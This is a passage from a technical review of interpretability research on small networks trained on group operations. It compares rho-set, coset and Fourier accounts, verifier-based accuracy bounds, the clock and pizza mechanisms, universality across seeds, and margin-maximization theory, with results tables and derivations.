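The two cases differ in the number of pairs. In $C_{113}$ no rotation except the identity leaves a vector in place, so the smallest $\rho$-set has 113 vectors and a complete circuit would need 12,769 neurons. A network has too few neurons for that, so they only sample the pairs, and the unwanted terms cancel only if the phases are balanced. For permutations, 25 neurons make the sum exact. In the $\rho$-set account, neurons have the same form in both cases, but only groups with suitable subgroups have the finite circuit and its cosets.

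A wider unification may be possible. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, a talk abstract from the Fields Institute, states that the seemingly conflicting circuits all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number's remainders modulo 2 and 3 determine its remainder modulo 6.

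### How many neurons an irrep needs

Under this account, irreps of the same dimension can require different numbers of neurons. Multiplying the standard irrep of $S_5$ by the sign gives another irrep of dimension 4, in which an odd permutation $\sigma$ sends $v_i$ to $-v_{\sigma(i)}$. A set closed under this action that contains $v_1$ must contain all five vectors and their negatives. A complete circuit for this irrep therefore needs $10^2 = 100$ neurons, compared with $5^2 = 25$ for the standard irrep.

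| Irrep of $S_5$ | Dimension | Smallest $\rho$-set | Pairs to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, −1 on swaps | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Five-dimensional, 1 on swaps | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues note that the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments favour irreps in order of these sizes. That would explain why the standard irrep is more common than its product with the sign, even though the product's character gives a larger margin. A six-dimensional circuit with all its pairs wouldn't fit into a layer of 128 neurons.

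### When the two properties coincide

The earlier accounts each identified a property of single lookup functions. Wu and colleagues relate the two through what they call a projected $\rho$-set, a function of the form

$$f(g) = a^\top\rho(g)v,$$

where $\rho$ is an irrep and some element other than the identity leaves $v$ in place.

Such a function is irrep-sparse, since it is a weighted sum of entries of $\rho(g)$. It is also coset-concentrated, because if $h$ is in the stabiliser of $v$, then $\rho(gh)v = \rho(g)v$, so $f$ is constant on each left coset of the stabiliser. In a neuron, $v$ appears on the other side of the matrix in $l(x)$, so $l(x)$ is constant on right cosets of the stabiliser of $v$, while $r(y)$ is constant on left cosets of the stabiliser of $w$. Some group element sends $v$ to $w$, so their stabilisers are conjugate. Stander and colleagues had observed this same arrangement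 of conjugate subgroups in trained neurons.

Neither property is enough alone. The standard character of $S_5$, which counts fixed objects and subtracts one, is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on any coset that contains the identity and another element. The indicator function of the permutations that preserve a division into a pair and a triple is constant on cosets but, as shown earlier, mixes several irreps.

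A short argument shows what happens when a function has both properties. Let $f(g) = \mathrm{tr}[\rho(g)A]$ be constant on the left cosets of $H$. Replacing $g$ by $gh$ changes nothing, so we can average over all $h$ in $H$:

$$f(g) = \mathrm{tr}[\rho(g)PA], \qquad P = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\rho(h).$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the vectors that $H$ fixes. If these vectors form a line spanned by a unit vector $v$, then $P = vv^\top$ and the function becomes $(A^\top v)^\top\rho(g)v$, which is a projected $\rho$-set.

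Wu and colleagues state this converse for every subgroup, but it does need the condition that $H$ fixes only a line. On $S_5$, take the function

$$f(\sigma) = [\sigma(3)=1] + [\sigma(4)=2] - \tfrac25,$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. It is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes 3 and 4, and it equals $v_1^\top\rho(\sigma)v_3 + v_2^\top\rho(\sigma)v_4$, so it uses only the standard irrep. Its coefficient matrix has rank two, however, and a single projected $\rho$-set has rank one. With the condition added, a function is a projected $\rho$-set exactly when it is both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. The gap matters little for the trained networks, because Wu and colleagues measured the rank of the coefficient matrices separately and found it close to one.

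### Compact proofs

Several descriptions of one network can fit its weights reasonably well, so a test that measures how much each leaves out would help. Wu and colleagues use a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), which is based on the idea that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input.

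A program called a verifier receives the weights, the group and an interpretation, and outputs a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the interpretation is wrong. A verifier that ignores the interpretation and outputs 0% meets this requirement, and so does one that tries all 14,400 inputs and reports the exact accuracy. An interpretation is useful if it lets a verifier compute a bound well above zero in less time than it takes to try every input.

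For the $\rho$-set account, the interpretation labels every neuron with its irrep and its vectors. The verifier then proceeds as follows.

1. It checks that the listed vectors really form $\rho$-sets, that $a$ is constant within each circuit and that every pair has equal weight, and builds an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's margin. Because of bi-equivariance this margin is the same for all inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough.
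3. For each input pair, it bounds how far the real logits can stray from the idealised ones. It needs the hidden activations for this, but not the 120 logits.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds the possible error. On those pairs the real network must answer correctly.

Trying all inputs takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$, for $m$ hidden neurons, and this verifier takes time proportional to $m|G|^2$.

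The coset verifier has the same design, and its idealised network replaces each lookup value with its coset average. The coset account doesn't specify which values the cosets receive or how the output weights vary outside the tested coset, so the verifier has to use the worst case for both.

In the version that Wu and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, they applied all this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$.

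| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| $\rho$-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The mean for $\rho$-sets obscures a split in the bounds, which are at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for roughly half. On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fit the $\rho$-set description, and these account for practically the whole average, with a mean bound of 91.7%.

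The coset verifier gave a bound of 0% every time. Its idealised networks have positive margins, but the bound on the error is much larger than those margins. This is partly because the output bias is large in these networks and the coset account doesn't mention it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without a bias for this test, but the bounds stayed at zero.

A bound of zero is weak evidence against an account, though. All 100 networks answer every input correctly, so the zero reflects a failure of the proof, and a proof can fail because one of its estimates is too pessimistic. There is also no rule for the best way to turn an informal explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions for cosets may have been unnecessarily strong. A high bound is stronger evidence for an account, because no choice of interpretation can raise the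 bound above the network's true accuracy. It supports the claim that the stated structure accounts for the right answers and that the remaining differences in the weights are too small to change them.

### The networks that don't fit

The other 45 networks also learned the task, and all are irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. Both earlier descriptions therefore apply to neurons in networks whose overall algorithm is still unclear. Wu and colleagues found two kinds of deviation.

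In some networks the vector $a$ differs between neurons of the same circuit. The change of variables then fails, because some dependence on $x$ and $y$ stays inside the ReLU. For example, suppose a candidate in the 25-neuron network differs from the right answer by a swap. Two neurons should detect the swap by comparing the same two places in opposite order. If both neurons use the same values, one of the differences is positive and that neuron fires. If their tables rank the two places in opposite orders, both differences can be negative, in which case neither neuron fires and the wrong candidate ties with the right one. Every neuron still tests its coset correctly, in the sense that its sum is zero on that coset, so the coset account alone doesn't rule out this failure.

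A network with extra neurons can compensate, and these networks evidently do, but they have higher loss and larger weights than networks with a constant $a$. This suggests to Wu and colleagues that training has ended in a poor local minimum. Within each network, the vectors all lie in one plane, and nobody has explained why.

Other networks lack neurons for some pairs $(v, w)$. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the double sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. If they are right, the exact circuit and the sampled one are two ends of a range, and some $S_5$ networks lie in between.

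### The coset interventions on a group without cosets

Stander and colleagues supported their account by altering trained networks and measuring how their accuracy changed. To test how specific those results are to networks that use cosets, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using cosets, because 53 is prime.

| Intervention, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy | Loss |
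|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of both inputs' values | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip the left sign only | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the right sign only | 0% | 17.2 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(0, 1)$ | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(1, 1)$ | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(-1, 1)$ | 83.17% | 0.780 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

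The pattern matches the one for $S_5$ in every row, and the Fourier account predicts most of it. Flipping the sign of a wave shifts its phase by half a turn. If both input waves flip, the shifts add up to a full turn and nothing changes. If only one flips, the output phase is off by half a turn, so the useful term $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ changes sign and the right answer gets the lowest score instead of the highest. This explains why the accuracy is exactly 0%, below the 1.9% that guessing would give.

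Replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the logits, as it does for permutations. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}[s] = \tfrac12(s + |s|)$, this only requires the $s$ terms to cancel across neurons, and in the cyclic circuit they cancel because the phases balance. Swapping the embeddings does damage even though addition is commutative, because each embedding then passes through a matrix that training had fitted to the other.

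The interventions could have refuted the coset account, had they gone the other way. But several algorithms would have passed.

### Two groups with one character table

A case where the accounts' predictions differ would provide better evidence. One candidate is a pair of groups for which every measurement based on characters gives the same result. Telling them apart requires a distinction that doesn't appear in symmetric groups.

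Irreps over the complex numbers come in three types. An irrep is of real type if some basis makes all its matrices real, and of complex type if its character takes any non-real values. It is of quaternionic type if its character is real but no basis makes all its matrices real. The average of $\chi_\rho(g^2)$ over the group is 1 for real type, 0 for complex type and −1 for quaternionic type. Wu and colleagues state their findings for groups whose irreps are all of real type, such as $S_n$.

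The dihedral group of order 104 consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group of order 104 has the same 52 rotations, but each of its other elements squares to the half turn instead of the identity. In the two-dimensional irrep with frequency $k$, a rotation $r$ by one step and an element $s$ outside the rotations have the matrices

$$\rho_k(r) = \begin{pmatrix} \zeta^k & 0 \\ 0 & \zeta^{-k} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_k(s) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \varepsilon \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \zeta = e^{2\pi i/52},$$

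where $\varepsilon = 1$ for the dihedral group and $\varepsilon = (-1)^k$ for the dicyclic one. The traces agree, and the two groups share their whole character table. All 25 two-dimensional irreps of the dihedral group are of real type, while the dicyclic group has 12 of real type and 13 quaternionic ones, those with odd $k$.

In June 2026 an independent researcher, in a first interpretability project, trained the same one-layer transformer on both groups with 138 seeds each. The dihedral group was easier to learn, with 129 runs generalising compared with 112 for the dicyclic group, which also took about twice as long. For 105 seeds, the networks generalised on both groups, and the researcher compared those networks using two measurements.

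The first tested whether the network holds information about cosets beyond what its irreps supply. A linear classifier predicted from the activations which coset of a normal subgroup contains the product, and a reference classifier predicted the same from only the few irreps that the network uses. On average, the first classifier did no better than the reference for either group.

The second measurement compared two fits to the logits, one using all entries of the irreps' matrices and one using only their traces. Using all entries explained an additional 0.063 of the variance for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The researcher had expected a larger value for the dicyclic group, because quaternionic matrices contain more independent numbers, and has no explanation for the opposite result. An earlier analysis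 of 27 seeds had found no significant difference.

This is weak evidence for choosing between the accounts. Both measurements are correlational, so they show what a classifier or a regression can extract, not what the network uses. The null result for cosets is also only weak evidence against them, because the $\rho$-set account predicts it. On that account, coset-concentrated neurons are built from irreps, so no coset information should remain after controlling for the irreps.

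The test is also limited because it covered only the seven proper normal subgroups, whereas the coset circuits for permutations rely on subgroups that aren't normal. For any normal subgroup, an irrep either maps every element of the subgroup to the identity matrix or has no non-zero vector that the whole subgroup fixes. Cosets of normal subgroups can therefore enter only through irreps that map all elements of a coset to the same matrix.

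The same pair of groups would allow a more direct test. Each reflection in the dihedral group forms, with the identity, a subgroup of order two that isn't normal, and it fixes every vector on a line in each two-dimensional irrep. Neurons for the dihedral group can therefore be both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps of the dicyclic group, only the identity fixes any nonzero vector, so a neuron that uses one of those irreps can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. Measuring the coset concentration of each neuron, as Stander and colleagues did for $S_5$, would show whether networks that learn those irreps compute the group operation without using cosets.

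## What is the same and what differs between trained networks

Two networks trained on $S_5$ can both answer every input correctly even though one uses only the sign and standard irreps and the other uses four irreps. Networks with the same irreps can also differ in how their neurons are organized, as in the 45 networks that the $\rho$-set account doesn't describe. Whether two networks have learned the same thing therefore depends on whether one compares their outputs, their irreps or the organization of their neurons.

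### Strong and weak universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. As Chughtai and colleagues describe it, the evidence came from image models, many of which have similar curve detectors in their early layers, with similar circuits behind them. If the hypothesis is true, researchers who analyze networks by hand can apply findings from one small network to others instead of having to analyze each new network separately.

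Groups are a convenient test case because the mathematics lists the possible features in advance. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks follow common principles, but each one implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. For networks trained on the same group, the claim splits further into six levels:

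- **Basis:** each neuron's weights come from a single irrep.
- **Family of circuits:** neurons that share an irrep combine according to a common scheme.
- **Selection:** the networks use the same irreps.
- **Number:** they use equally many.
- **Order:** they learn them in the same order.
- **Mechanism:** the layers compute the product in the same way, down to the arrangement of phases.

Strong universality requires all six, and weak universality only the basis and the family.

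### A survey of seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network and a transformer on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. The groups were $C_{113}$, $C_{118}$, $S_5$, $S_6$, $A_5$ and the dihedral groups $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$ of polygons with 59 and 61 sides. They counted an irrep as key for a network if the similarity between its character and the logits exceeded 0.005.

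On average, the key irreps explain at least 99% of the variance in the input tables of the one-hidden-layer networks and 93% to 99% in their output weights. In the transformers, they explain at least 94% of the variance in the embedding and 97% in the output map. These percentages are weaker evidence for a network with many key irreps, because that many irreps would also explain much of the variance in a random function. Deleting parts of the hidden activations is a better test. The table gives the mean loss of the one-hidden-layer networks in three conditions: unchanged, without the $\rho(ab)$ terms of the key irreps, and with only those terms.

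| Group | Unchanged | Without $\rho(ab)$ | Only $\rho(ab)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 5.95 | $6.9\times10^{-3}$ |
| $C_{118}$ | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ | 8.72 | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ |
| $D_{59}$ | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ | 12.37 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| $D_{61}$ | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ | 12.00 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| $S_5$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 11.72 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| $S_6$ | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | 12.17 | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ |
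| $A_5$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 9.82 | $5.3\times10^{-7}$ |

Every network type depends on the $\rho(ab)$ terms. For the five non-abelian groups, those terms alone give a lower loss than the whole network. For the two cyclic groups, they give a loss several hundred times higher, though still far below chance. Chughtai and colleagues summarise the result as no damage to performance, which is too generous for the cyclic groups. The loss may be higher there because these networks use many weak frequencies, some of which fall below the threshold. With only four seeds, a single unusual network could also dominate the mean.

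The survey is good evidence that trained networks share a basis, but weaker evidence that they share a family of circuits, because the coset and $\rho$-set accounts also predict that $\rho(ab)$ appears in the activations.

The main evidence on which irreps networks learn, how many, and in what order comes from 50 further seeds of the one-hidden-layer network on $S_5$. The sign and standard irreps appear most often. Their product and both five-dimensional irreps appear less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appears. Networks most often have two key irreps, typically the sign and the standard, but some have more. Across the survey, transformers consistently use fewer irreps than the one-hidden-layer networks, despite having more parameters.

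The networks consistently learn the sign irrep first, and they usually learn lower-dimensional irreps before higher-dimensional ones. However, networks that end with the same irreps may have learned them in different orders. In one run, irreps appeared at different times, which produced two separate phases of grokking. The architecture and training data were the same across seeds, so the differences between networks show that strong universality fails on this task.

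### Why dimension doesn't predict the choice

Some networks trained on $S_5$ used irreps of dimension greater than 4, and the two four-dimensional irreps were not equally common. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the opposite in both cases because they thought networks would prefer simple irreps, and they measured simplicity by dimension. The smallest irreps that can identify the answer on $S_5$ have dimension 4.

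A higher-dimensional irrep has more matrix entries to learn, but its character also separates the right answer from the wrong ones by a larger margin. The table lists these margins, calculated from the characters of $S_5$ at equal logit size, and the number of vector pairs that a complete $\rho$-set circuit has to cover.

| Irrep of $S_5$ | Dimension | Margin of character | Pairs to cover | Frequency over 50 seeds |
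|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 | 4 | Among the most common |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 25 | Among the most common |
| Five-dimensional, −1 on swaps | 5 | 4 | 36 | Less common |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 3 | 100 | Less common |
| Five-dimensional, 1 on swaps | 5 | 4 | 100 | Less common |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 5 | 400 | Never |

The margin gets the order almost exactly backwards. Dimension gets the extremes right but can't explain why the standard irrep is more common than its product with the sign, or why the five-dimensional irreps are about as common as that product. The number of pairs accounts for both, in line with the order by smallest $\rho$-set that Wu and colleagues pointed out. (They list a smallest set of 12 vectors for the five-dimensional irrep that is 1 on swaps, but it has a set of 10, one for each pair of objects.)

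The match is imperfect. The irrep with 36 pairs should be clearly more common than the two with 100, yet Chughtai and colleagues describe all three as about equally common. Wu and colleagues also found this match after the frequencies were known, and only for one group.

$A_5$ would be a sharper test. Its non-trivial irreps have dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5. Dimension favours the three-dimensional ones, but their smallest $\rho$-set has 12 vectors, the corners of an icosahedron, compared with 5 for the four-dimensional irrep and 6 for the five-dimensional one. The $\rho$-set account therefore predicts that the three-dimensional irreps are the least common. The survey includes $A_5$, but four seeds per architecture are too few to compare frequencies.

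Even a correct measure of an irrep's complexity would predict only how often networks learn it, not which irreps a network trained from a particular seed learns. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the random initial weights may already contain traces of the irreps the network will learn.

### Approximate cosets

For addition modulo a prime, all non-trivial irreps have dimension 2 and the same smallest $\rho$-set size, so neither measure distinguishes one frequency from another. Networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies, and those with different architectures also seem to use different mechanisms, such as the clock and the pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that a sufficiently abstract description covers all of these networks.

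Their description starts from a neuron with frequency $k$ that adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$. If $k$ shares a factor with the modulus $n$, the waves take equal values on whole cosets. Modulo 66, for example, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so the neuron sees only the remainder of each input modulo 6. If $k$ and $n$ share no factor, there are no such cosets, but some numbers still look nearly alike to the neuron. Let $d$ be the number for which $kd$ leaves remainder 1 modulo $n$. Adding $d$ to an input then changes the angle by only $2\pi/n$, the smallest possible amount. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of such steps around a number $c$:

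$$\{c-k_1d,\;\dots,\;c-d,\;c,\;c+d,\;\dots,\;c+k_2d\}.$$

At frequency 14 modulo 113, the steps have size 8, the same size as the error that was almost undetectable at that frequency in the earlier example. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly, but with exact cosets. Each remainder places a number in one coset, and the cosets have only that number in common. McCracken and colleagues therefore call their scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In this scheme, a network uses a few frequencies, gives each one neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets, and adds up the outputs.

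To estimate how many frequencies are enough, suppose that a network uses $m$ random frequencies with equal weight. A wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one only if all $m$ waves are close to their peaks there. The probability of this falls exponentially with $m$, and only about $n/2$ errors need ruling out, so $m$ has to grow only like the logarithm of $n$. In detail, the margin exceeds $\delta m$ with probability at least $q$ if

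$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $q = \tfrac12$ and $\delta = \pi/e^3 \approx 0.156$, the condition is $m > \ln n$. For $n = 113$, the smallest $m$ that satisfies it is five frequencies, which gives a margin of at least 0.78. The five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied give a margin of 2.41. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the margin, so the formula is an estimate and not a strict guarantee.

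McCracken and colleagues tested the scheme on fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers and on transformers with one to four layers and either constant or ordinary attention. They trained networks from ten seeds at each point of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, and over much of the grid they could replace the first-layer neurons with pure waves without reducing accuracy. Neurons in later layers of transformers also contained waves in $a+b$. A logarithmic curve fits the number of frequencies well for moduli from 3 to 4,999 in fully connected networks and from 7 to 4,013 in transformers.

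*The Clock and the Pizza* reported that many networks had embeddings that didn't look like circles. McCracken and colleagues found that plotting two directions with the same frequency gives a circle, while plotting two with different frequencies gives these other curves.

These results make a common basis for modular addition much more secure. The claim of a common algorithm is weaker, because the definition of an approximate coset excludes very little. The paper itself notes that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies its theorem about approximate cosets. Such a neuron's test is also much softer than an exact coset test. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two inputs, including phases, the neuron computes

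$$\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos x+\cos y] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[2\cos\frac{x+y}{2}\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\Big].$$

For any given sum $x+y$, the factor with $x-y$ makes the neuron fire for about half of the pairs. Only the average strength of firing depends on the sum, and it is proportional to $|\cos\frac{x+y}{2}|$. In the 25-neuron network for $S_5$, by contrast, a neuron that fires rules out its coset completely.

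The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. The exact theorem cannot split a prime modulus into smaller factors, yet whether the modulus is prime or composite makes little difference to the number of frequencies. The logarithm comes from the behaviour of random waves, not from factorisation. However, exact cosets seem to matter when they exist. Across 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, all architectures preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66.

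The number of frequencies also depends on architectural details unrelated to the task. Adding a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer to a fully connected network reduces the number from about $n/2$ to a few. The embedding table doesn't enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, because it can be merged into the next layer's weights. It must therefore change which solution training finds, but McCracken and colleagues don't know how.

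They conjecture that networks trained on any group learn exact or approximate cosets. They tested only cyclic groups and relied on the coset account for permutation groups, so the conjecture remains open for other groups.

### Clocks and pizzas compared by shape

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject the claim that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They trained four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two are transformers, one with ordinary attention, which supposedly learns the clock, and one with constant attention, which supposedly learns the pizza. The other two have no attention. One adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ before the hidden layer, and the other concatenates them.

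Instead of looking at single neurons, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take all the neurons with one frequency and record their inputs, before the ReLU, for each of the 3,481 pairs. Each pair becomes a point, and the points form a shape. Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the angles of $a$ and $b$ at that frequency. If every neuron has equal phases for its two inputs, two coordinates describe the whole shape,

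$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\;\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b),$$

and the points fill a disc. This is the sum of two points on a circle, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the shape needs four coordinates,

$$(\cos\theta_a,\;\sin\theta_a,\;\cos\theta_b,\;\sin\theta_b),$$

and is a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc.

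They applied this to trained networks from the original clock and pizza experiments. Both had discs, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The network that concatenates embeddings had a torus, with four directions each explaining about 25%.

They then compared phases across 703 trained networks of each architecture, according to the appendix, though the main text seems to give 703 as the total. A neuron with equal phases fires most strongly when $a = b$, so they recorded the pair $(a, b)$ at which each neuron fires most. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two distributions and is zero if they are identical.

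| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and constant attention | 0.034 |
| Constant attention and adding | 0.097 |
| Ordinary attention and adding | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenating | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and concatenating | 0.199 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 |

A figure caption in the paper gives 0.024 for the two kinds of attention. The two transformers are by far the closest pair, although the difference between them is statistically significant.

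For networks with one to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds per model. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The first layer usually formed a disc in both transformers and in the network that adds, and a torus in the one that concatenates. The logits mostly formed a circle in all four models. Where the logits seemed to form a disc, the cases checked by hand had a hole too small for the method to detect.

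This is good evidence that ordinary attention doesn't produce the clock in its original form, in which the attention layer computes $\cos\omega(a+b)$ before the hidden layer. The evidence comes from the trained networks. The theorem about discs and tori can't establish this alone, because it assumes that a neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which already excludes the clock. The trained networks don't fit that assumption perfectly, since some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also receive a wave in $a+b$, which the attention layer must have computed. The paper describes attention as a weak non-linearity, so the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues found in attention heads is real but contributes only part of the product.

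The paper overstates the similarity of the two transformers when it calls them very close under all metrics. Of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced to separate clocks from pizzas, the discrepancy between the transformers is 0.77 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Gradient symmetricity therefore still separates the two architectures on average, although individual networks overlap.

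Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either the torus or a linear projection of it. This proposed universal shape is also broad, and it follows from the common basis, because any neuron that adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$ computes such a projection. The boundary between mechanisms is a more specific finding. Logits depend on $a-b$ in disc networks but not in torus networks, so the main division is between networks that concatenate the embeddings and networks that add or mix them. The type of attention matters much less.

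### Changing the learning rule

Most of the networks described so far learned by backpropagation with similar optimisers, so their common features might come from the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train networks on the same task, addition modulo 31. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the reference method was backpropagation with Adam.

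The number of neurons in a circuit depends partly on the learning rule. The study's main intervention rescales the gradient of each first-layer neuron at every step, so that all neurons receive signals of equal size. This raised the effective number of neurons taking part, calculated from the sizes of their outgoing weights, from 154 to 254 out of 256, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity, gave an effective count of about 235.

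The number of frequencies the networks need also changes. Of the 15 frequencies modulo 31, the reference networks need 6.7 on average to recover 95% of their full accuracy, while the networks trained with deep feedback control need 9.3. With only the eight strongest frequencies kept, accuracy is 97% for the reference networks but 86% for those with equalised gradients.

Sager and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same. Part of their evidence is that waves in $a+b-c$, fitted to the logits of the training pairs, classify every unseen pair correctly for both the reference and the equalised networks. This is weak evidence, because even a network that had only memorised its training pairs should pass the test. The fitted function depends only on $a+b-c$, so it peaks at the same value of $a+b-c$ for every pair and classifies either all pairs correctly or none.

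The share of logit variance that these waves explain is more informative. It is 57% for the reference networks, 42% with equalised gradients and 90% with deep feedback control. The trigonometric part is present under all three rules, but a large part of the logits has some other form in the reference and equalised-gradient networks. That remainder correlates at only 0.235 between reference networks trained from different seeds, so it probably isn't a second algorithm that they all share.

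Other checks support the conclusion better. Removing the six strongest frequencies reduces the reference networks' accuracy to 19%, whereas removing six random ones reduces it to 62%. With equalised gradients, the accuracies are 46% and 71%. The logits of two reference networks with different seeds correlate at 0.446, and correlations between networks trained with different rules are similar, from 0.427 to 0.467. Changing the learning rule therefore changes the outputs about as much as changing the seed does.

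Sager and colleagues also found no networks that use the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 under every training rule that led to generalisation, including eight other optimisers. The architecture alone could explain this, because these networks have separate weights for $a$ and $b$, which allow independent phases.

### Whether it is the same algorithm

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "algorithm". Chughtai and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues use it for what a group of neurons with one irrep or frequency computes. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network and leave the details of each circuit open. They compare this with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical form that carries out the procedure. Clocks and pizzas are two versions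 of one algorithm by the broader definition, but a network with a disc and a network with a torus still differ by the narrower one.

The two definitions also differ in what they predict. The broad description is enough to predict that each neuron in a new network will have one frequency, and roughly how many frequencies the network will use. Predicting which inputs have small margins requires the detailed description. In a disc network, these are pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. A description may cover more networks because it rules out less, so its success across many seeds is weaker evidence than the success of a narrower description.

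The table applies the six levels to the two tasks with the most evidence. For dihedral groups, $S_6$ and $A_5$, the survey supports a common basis but is too small to test most of the other levels.

| Level | Addition modulo $n$ | Composition in $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Held up, most clearly in the first hidden layer | Held up |
| Family of circuits | Held up for a broad family | Held up in part: the $\rho$-set circuit fits 55 of 100 networks |
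| Selection | Failed | Failed, though some irreps are much more common |
| Number | Failed, though the average grows like $\ln n$ for a given architecture | Failed |
| Order | Untested in these studies | Failed, though the sign comes first |
| Mechanism | Failed: some networks have discs and others tori | Failed: 45 of 100 networks deviate from the $\rho$-set circuit |

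## Why training settles on single representations

A network can compute a group operation perfectly without any neuron specialising in one irrep. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, build such a network for addition modulo $p$ from $2p^2$ squaring neurons, two for each input pair. The two neurons raise the right answer's logit on their own pair and cancel on every other. Their weights are single spikes, which contain all frequencies equally. Accuracy therefore can't explain why trained neurons have one frequency each. Of the two theoretical explanations, one concerns the best solution under a limit on weight size, and the other concerns the path that training takes.

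### The margin argument

The network in the first argument has no biases, and its neurons square their input:

$$f(c \mid a,b) = \sum_i \big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c).$$

Doubling all weights multiplies every logit by eight, so a margin means little unless the size of the weights is fixed. Morwani and colleagues measure that size by

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \|(u_i,v_i,w_i)\|^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

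where the inner norm is the ordinary length of all the weights of neuron $i$. They look for the networks of size 1 whose smallest margin over all input pairs is as large as possible. A theorem by Wei and colleagues from 2019 connects this problem to training. If the loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm, and the penalty's strength shrinks to zero, the margin of the best solution approaches this maximum.

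For addition modulo an odd prime $p$, with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the complete addition table as data, every neuron in every maximum-margin network has a single frequency, equal amplitudes in its three weight vectors, and an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases. These are the weights Gromov had written down. Every maximum-margin network also has at least one neuron for each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies.

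The proof replaces the highest wrong logit by the average of all the wrong logits. The resulting quantity is a sum over neurons, so each neuron can be optimised separately. Averaged over all inputs, one neuron contributes

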